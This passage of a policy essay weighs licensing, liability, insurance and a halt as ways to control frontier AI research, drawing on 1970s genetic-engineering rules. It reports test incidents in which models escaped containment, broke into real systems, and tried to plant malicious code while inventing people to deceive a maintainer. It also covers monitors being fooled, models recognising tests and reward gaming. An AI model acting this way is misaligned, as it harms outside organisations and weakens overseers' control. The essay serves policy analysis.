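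CCIA, which represents technology companies, argues that a single set of national rules would speed up AI adoption and save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. A milder objection is that someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective", and each of two laws can be stricter in a different way.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and their bills will have to start again in the new Congress. They will hold 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. In September President Trump suggested he would not sign new AI rules because existing powers were adequate, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

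### The White House Accord

The US administration has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

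The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to apply. This may not matter much if they spend the month learning how each company works. A larger weakness is that a company could ignore an auditor's advice without breaking any law.

Voluntary limits can work for a time. Scientists followed Paul Berg's moratorium in 1974, though they were not competing for hundreds of millions of customers. Britain also began with voluntary reporting of genetic experiments in 1976, but the government had already accepted a plan to make reporting compulsory. There is no such plan to make the accord compulsory.

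### Should AI development need a licence?

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to requiring a licence to release advanced AI models. Developers would have to submit these models to the Energy Department before deployment, and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers who released a model without complying would face a penalty of $1 million a day. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

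The Sanders and Casar bill would go further by pausing the development of advanced AI until a new department writes safety rules. The department would monitor models throughout their life cycle, and a company that violated the pause could lose its legal right to exist.

Supporters of licensing can argue that a model may be dangerous as soon as it exists, because its developer uses it, someone may try to steal it, and it may escape during a test. A review just before release comes too late for those risks, and damages are a weak deterrent when the harm exceeds what the developer could pay.

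Competition strengthens the argument for licensing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Requiring every company to hold a licence that limits development removes that disadvantage, at least within one country.

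Licensing would also cost less to run than the inspections in Shavell's restaurant example, because so few companies train the largest models. If a review cost $50 million, it would add half a percent to a $10 billion development budget. Delay would probably cost developers much more than the review fee.

Opponents fear that this delay would help China. *Reason* argues that time spent on compliance could go to keeping America's lead. The Sanders and Casar bill would have the government seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but its pause would start in the United States whether or not other countries agreed. An American pause would reduce the total risk only if foreign developers were far enough behind or also slowed down.

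Officials would also struggle to predict what a training run will produce. A virologist who proposes to make H5N1 airborne has named the dangerous property in advance, but an AI developer usually aims for better general performance and may discover a dangerous skill only by testing the finished model. This is a serious problem for a ban on "superintelligence", which the bill's summary defines partly as matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks. A developer could reach that level without knowing beforehand.

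A licence could require certain precautions for every training run above a given size, without relying on a prediction of what the model will be able to do. These could include blocking live internet access during risky tests, strongly protecting the weights and having a tested way to shut the model down. The NIH guidelines worked in much the same way. Inspectors can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet more easily than they can forecast a model's abilities.

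Any such rule needs a threshold, usually measured in computing operations. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, but better methods may let them build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its threshold of 10^26 operations, but not lower it. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, which would need Congress's approval. Both arrangements protect small developers from gradually expanding regulation, but they may leave smaller models unregulated even when those models have become dangerous.

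Opponents of licensing also have reason to worry about political abuse. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its models in June. Even if the two decisions were unrelated, a licensing office would give any administration another way to reward friends and punish critics. Published standards, written reasons and quick access to a court would reduce that danger. The FRONTIER Act provides all three to some extent, but it would let the commerce secretary stop a developer for weeks before a judge could review the evidence.

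## Has AI research reached the threshold for stricter control?

An accident in AI research could plausibly do more damage than a developer and its insurers could pay for, but no accident so far has come close. Whether AI research has reached the threshold therefore depends on how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Britain and the United States put controls on genetic manipulation before anyone had seen an accident. By that standard, AI research has reached the threshold, because models under test have already broken into the computers of real organisations. A government that requires proof that a model could cause a catastrophe can fairly conclude that it has not, because no such proof exists.

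### Early proposals to control AI research

Writers proposed controls on AI research long before these incidents. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys their ideas. It deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of tasks.

The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board to review research projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. But he did not consider AI urgent and suggested gathering more information first. The sociologist James Hughes argued that governments should regulate AGI as they had regulated earlier technologies, through state agencies and cooperation between countries.

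Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, proposed a treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. A body of experts would decide whether a kind of research raised a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, member states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. Wilson wrote soon after the bird flu experiments of 2011, and thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate risk of global catastrophe. He also doubted that courts could deal with unlikely scientific disasters. He cited the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, whose own scientists had assessed its risks.

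The law professor John McGinnis thought governments should fund research into safe AGI instead of regulating AGI development. A government could do both, since NIH funded genetic manipulation research and set the safety rules for it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy considered regulation one of the most promising medium-term proposals, but unlikely to come soon because most academics did not take the danger seriously. They also predicted that rules on AI applications would probably not extend to basic research. They have been right so far, since no American or European law requires permission to train a model.

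Posner's board could stop a project only after finding an undue risk, while Wilson's experts would need just a reasonable level of concern. The evidence from 2026 comes much closer to meeting Wilson's test than Posner's.

### How much harm could come from development alone?

Most lawsuits against AI companies concern finished products, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. Research creates different risks. A model may attack other people's computers during a test, be stolen before release, or sabotage the work its developer gives it.

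Liability is less able to deal with these risks if the harm exceeds the developer's assets, its insurers' capital, or what money could repair. The NotPetya malware of 2017 gives a rough idea of what a runaway cyberattack can cost. Russian military hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

If a model under test did that much damage, Alphabet could pay for it. A small developer such as Mistral could not, but its insurers might be able to, so compulsory insurance would be the natural remedy. Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover about $20 billion for one company. If an accident cost $50 billion, Anthropic or OpenAI might be unable to pay in full, although Alphabet probably still could.

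Moving research from a start-up to a richer company makes compensation more likely after an accident that costs tens of billions of dollars. No company, however, could compensate for a catastrophe in which people permanently lost control of powerful AI systems.

Because negligence law seldom covers lost business, liability for a cyberattack could also fail well before the developer ran out of money.

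### Harm during research in 2026

Models have gained access to real systems, or tried to, in several kinds of test.

| Incident | Was the model supposed to have internet access? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Four tests of Anthropic models, found in July and August 2026 | No, but a configuration error connected them | The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems |
| OpenAI tests, disclosed in July | No | The models broke out and compromised parts of Hugging Face |
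| A British government test, 25 to 28 July | Yes | Agents tried to plant malicious code and deceive people |
| An OpenAI research model, 20 September | No | The model gained limited internet access |

The British test is the best documented. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It switched on internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards to find out what the models could do at their most capable.

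According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 attempts. Nine of the ten were among the 43 attempts made by Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval, but the project's maintainer refused.

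AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

Anthropic was slower to discover one of its own incidents, which happened in January but was found only in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's earlier search of about 141,000 test records, which found three other cases of unauthorised access but missed this one. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation, and may have believed it.

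OpenAI has twice paused some of its model training. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training while it strengthened its test environments. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model reached the internet. The emergency shutdown had also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

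The incidents show that containment can fail through human error as well as through a model's ingenuity.

But no incident has yet shown that a model can cause a catastrophe. Nobody has reported a death, or a loss too large for the developer to pay. The incidents also do not show a model seeking power for its own sake. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task they had been given, and it could not be sure when they understood that their targets were real. Some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. We therefore cannot use the tests to estimate how often such behaviour would happen under other conditions.

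A model can do damage without hostile aims, though. An agent that will deceive strangers to finish a test could do the same to finish a task with more serious consequences.

### Why the risk is still low

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

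METR's review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. The company removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But a regulator would not normally let a laboratory decide whether the public could read an inspection report.

The risk was rated low because the models have limited ability, so the rating will no longer hold once they gain the abilities they lack. Good containment might have kept the risk low even as models improved. Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to.

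METR had much fuller access for a second review, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR attributed much of the increase to AI itself. The estimate is uncertain, and thezvi quotes a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

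In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. Crossing it would mean that research had sped up, not that a model could do more harm than Anthropic could pay for.

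METR published that review on 5 November, about 16 weeks after 15 July, the date it applied to. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it would have made progress in that time that would previously have taken about seven months. A careful review can therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

In August, Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia.

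### What experts disagree about

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the speech in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the difference. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

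Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society. But they argue that its effects will arrive more slowly, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient to AI's risks.

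The argument about slow change is more convincing for finished products than for research. A hospital may take years to trust an AI system with its patients, which gives regulators time to act. But a model that escapes from a test can cause harm before anyone adopts it. The argument about resilience applies in both cases, since a careful software maintainer stopped the malicious code in July.

The main disagreement for a government to weigh is over what would happen after a serious escape. Christiano and Hinton fear that people might be unable to regain control. But if society can usually detect and repair the damage, as it has so far, accidents may stay small enough for developers to pay for. Past incidents cannot settle this, because the models that worry Christiano and Hinton most do not exist yet.

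### Comparing AI with genetic manipulation

In 1977, specialists could largely settle the argument over *E. coli* K-12 by examining what was known about one strain of bacteria. AI developers have no equivalent to that strain, because each new model may behave differently from the last. In 2026, OpenAI's existing tests missed unwanted behaviour in a model designed to work alone for long periods. The company noticed the behaviour only when a limited number of staff began using the model.

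Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also states that abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that a model may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A bacterium does not behave differently because it is being tested, so the hazard from AI is harder to measure than the one the scientists at Asilomar faced, even though developers can run far more tests than a microbiologist could.

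In both fields, containment combines isolation with measures to limit the harm from an escape. NIH relied on physical barriers and on weakened bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. AI developers rely on isolated computers and on training meant to make a model behave well if it gets out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone was not enough. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors them, and has its strongest models search for ways out.

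Roy Curtiss could estimate how many bacteria would escape on clothing or down the drain because bacteria do not look for gaps in the barriers, but a capable AI model may. However, a developer can often read a model's reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Reading a model's reasoning will offer less protection if future models can plan without writing their plans down.

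The two fields are also funded differently. NIH could control most American research on genetic manipulation through its grants, but investors and customers pay for frontier AI. The government could attach safety conditions to its own contracts, but a developer can keep working without those contracts. Anthropic continued to develop models after the Pentagon banned it in February 2026. Controlling all the main developers would require a law.

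Enforcing that law should be easier than it was for genetic manipulation. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, far fewer than the companies and universities that worked on genetic manipulation, and they need large, conspicuous data centres to do it. But inspecting only the developers would not be enough. The July incident happened at a government institute, and an outside partner had built all the tests in which Anthropic's models reached real systems by mistake.

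The speed of AI research is a larger obstacle. NIH left its first guidelines almost unchanged for two and a half years. At Anthropic's recent pace, AI research would progress as much in that time as in five years at the earlier rate. Detailed rules about what models can do would soon be obsolete. A basic rule, such as keeping dangerous tests off the internet, might last longer.

Britain and the United States each risked little by controlling genetic manipulation without waiting for the other, because both imposed similar precautions and the most feared experiments turned out to be safe. But a country that slows its AI research while others do not may lose its lead to one with weaker safeguards. This is a strong objection to a national halt, but a much weaker one to containment rules. Better isolation and monitoring would reduce the chance of an accident at an American laboratory whatever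 Chinese laboratories did, and would slow the work less than a halt.

### How the comparison can mislead

The history of genetic manipulation can make AI look safer than it is. Most of the hazards that scientists feared in 1974 did not exist, and NIH soon relaxed its rules. The similarity of the early fears is not enough reason to expect the same of AI. Developers are competing to build models that can overcome more obstacles with less help, while the K-12 strain of E. coli did not become more capable each year. The evidence of 2026 has also increased the worry about AI, whereas new evidence in the 1970s soon eased fears about genetic manipulation.

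The comparison can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. A microbe that escapes can feed itself, multiply and disappear into the environment, while a frontier model needs powerful computers that their owners can usually switch off. Developers also keep detailed records, which nobody has for an escaped bacterium, so they can find an accident months later and work out what happened, as Anthropic did. Software companies can repair the flaws that a model exploits, often with help from AI.

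Controls on AI research might also delay more useful work than the 1974 pause in biology, when scientists postponed a few experiments and most of the field was unaffected. A frontier model can help with medicine, mathematics and computer security, so preventing its development would delay work in all three.

The argument that AI is easier to contain is persuasive for today's models, as long as they stay on computers their developers control. It would not apply to a stolen model running on a criminal's machines, and it weakens as models get better at avoiding detection. For future models, the greater danger is probably in assuming that fears about AI will fade as fears about recombinant DNA did.

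### Is liability enough?

Supporters of liability alone can point out that the largest AI developers could easily have paid for the harm from every known accident during research. These developers also keep the records that a victim would need to trace the harm. The farmers near Pirbright and Janet Parker's family had no such records. If the risk of catastrophe is low, as METR believes, a government could let developers work and make them pay for their mistakes.

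Strict control could also suppress useful research. AISI was testing dangerous abilities so that others could prepare for them. If each test had required a licence, AISI might have run fewer of them and learned less.

This case is strong for accidents that cost less than a developer owns. But it assumes that victims can recover their losses, which current negligence law often prevents, and that catastrophe will remain unlikely. METR called the risk low because the models were limited in July. They will not stay that limited, so its reasoning gives little assurance about future risk.

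Liability also has less effect on a government laboratory. If the July attack had succeeded, victims might have sued AISI for allowing internet access without live monitoring, but taxpayers would have paid any damages.

### Would insurance be enough?

Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones. AI research suits insurers better than virology in one respect, because AI developers can produce millions of test records in which to look for near misses. Insurers could charge less to developers who use isolated computers, constant monitoring and a shutdown system that works. They could also cover outside testers, who may have far less money than the developers.

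Insurance would add little incentive to prevent the worst disasters. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a one in 10,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society. Under strict liability without insurance, it would save the developer $2.5 million a year. With $20 billion of cover and an insurer that noticed the precaution, the developer and insurer together would save at most $3.5 million.

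A government might still choose insurance if it believed that most accidents would cost billions rather than trillions.

### Does frontier research need a licence?

The argument for a licence is that someone outside the company should decide, before dangerous work begins, whether its precautions are good enough. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

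A licensing office could demand the same documents and make its own decision. Its staff would not lose sales by delaying a model. The American government currently has only a voluntary review process, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that the government had not published the details.

Dario Amodei has supported part of this idea. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says he argued in June for giving the government power to block model releases. But that power would not have stopped any of the accidents in testing. A research licence would also have to cover training, tests and internal use.

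Opponents can reply that officials would have to judge something that developers cannot measure. OpenAI admits that it may be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge in complex ways. Officials might therefore refuse every application if they demanded proof of safety, but they would add little protection if they accepted the company's word.

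Licences that specified containment would avoid part of this problem, because they would address the failures of 2026 without requiring anyone to estimate the probability of a takeover. They would be less useful against a model that behaved well throughout testing and caused harm only after staff had begun to trust it.

### The case for a halt

A halt makes the most sense if a catastrophe is both plausible and irreversible. Anyone who shares Christiano's view of the next three years has good reason to want research to stop before better models exist, rather than after one has escaped. The acceleration that METR found strengthens this argument because it leaves less time to develop safeguards.

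Some developers have themselves called for restraint. In June 2026, Anthropic used its company blog to call for a global pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), three months before Amodei asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop its most advanced training for a week or two and then resume, but not that competitors would all accept a halt lasting years.

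A halt would also need a condition for ending it. The scientists at Asilomar could end their moratorium because they had agreed on graded safeguards for most experiments. AI researchers have no agreed test for whether a more capable model is safe, and METR found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment even in the company's July models. A government could let training resume once developers met containment standards, but the people most worried about an AI takeover would doubt that those standards could contain a much more capable model. If the government instead waited for proof of safety, the halt might never end.

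Enforcement abroad would be even harder. A treaty like Wilson's could remove the advantage of stopping last if inspectors could detect large training runs in every country capable of them. Without such a treaty, an American pause would give foreign developers time to catch up, so its value would depend partly on how much safety research American laboratories completed during the pause.
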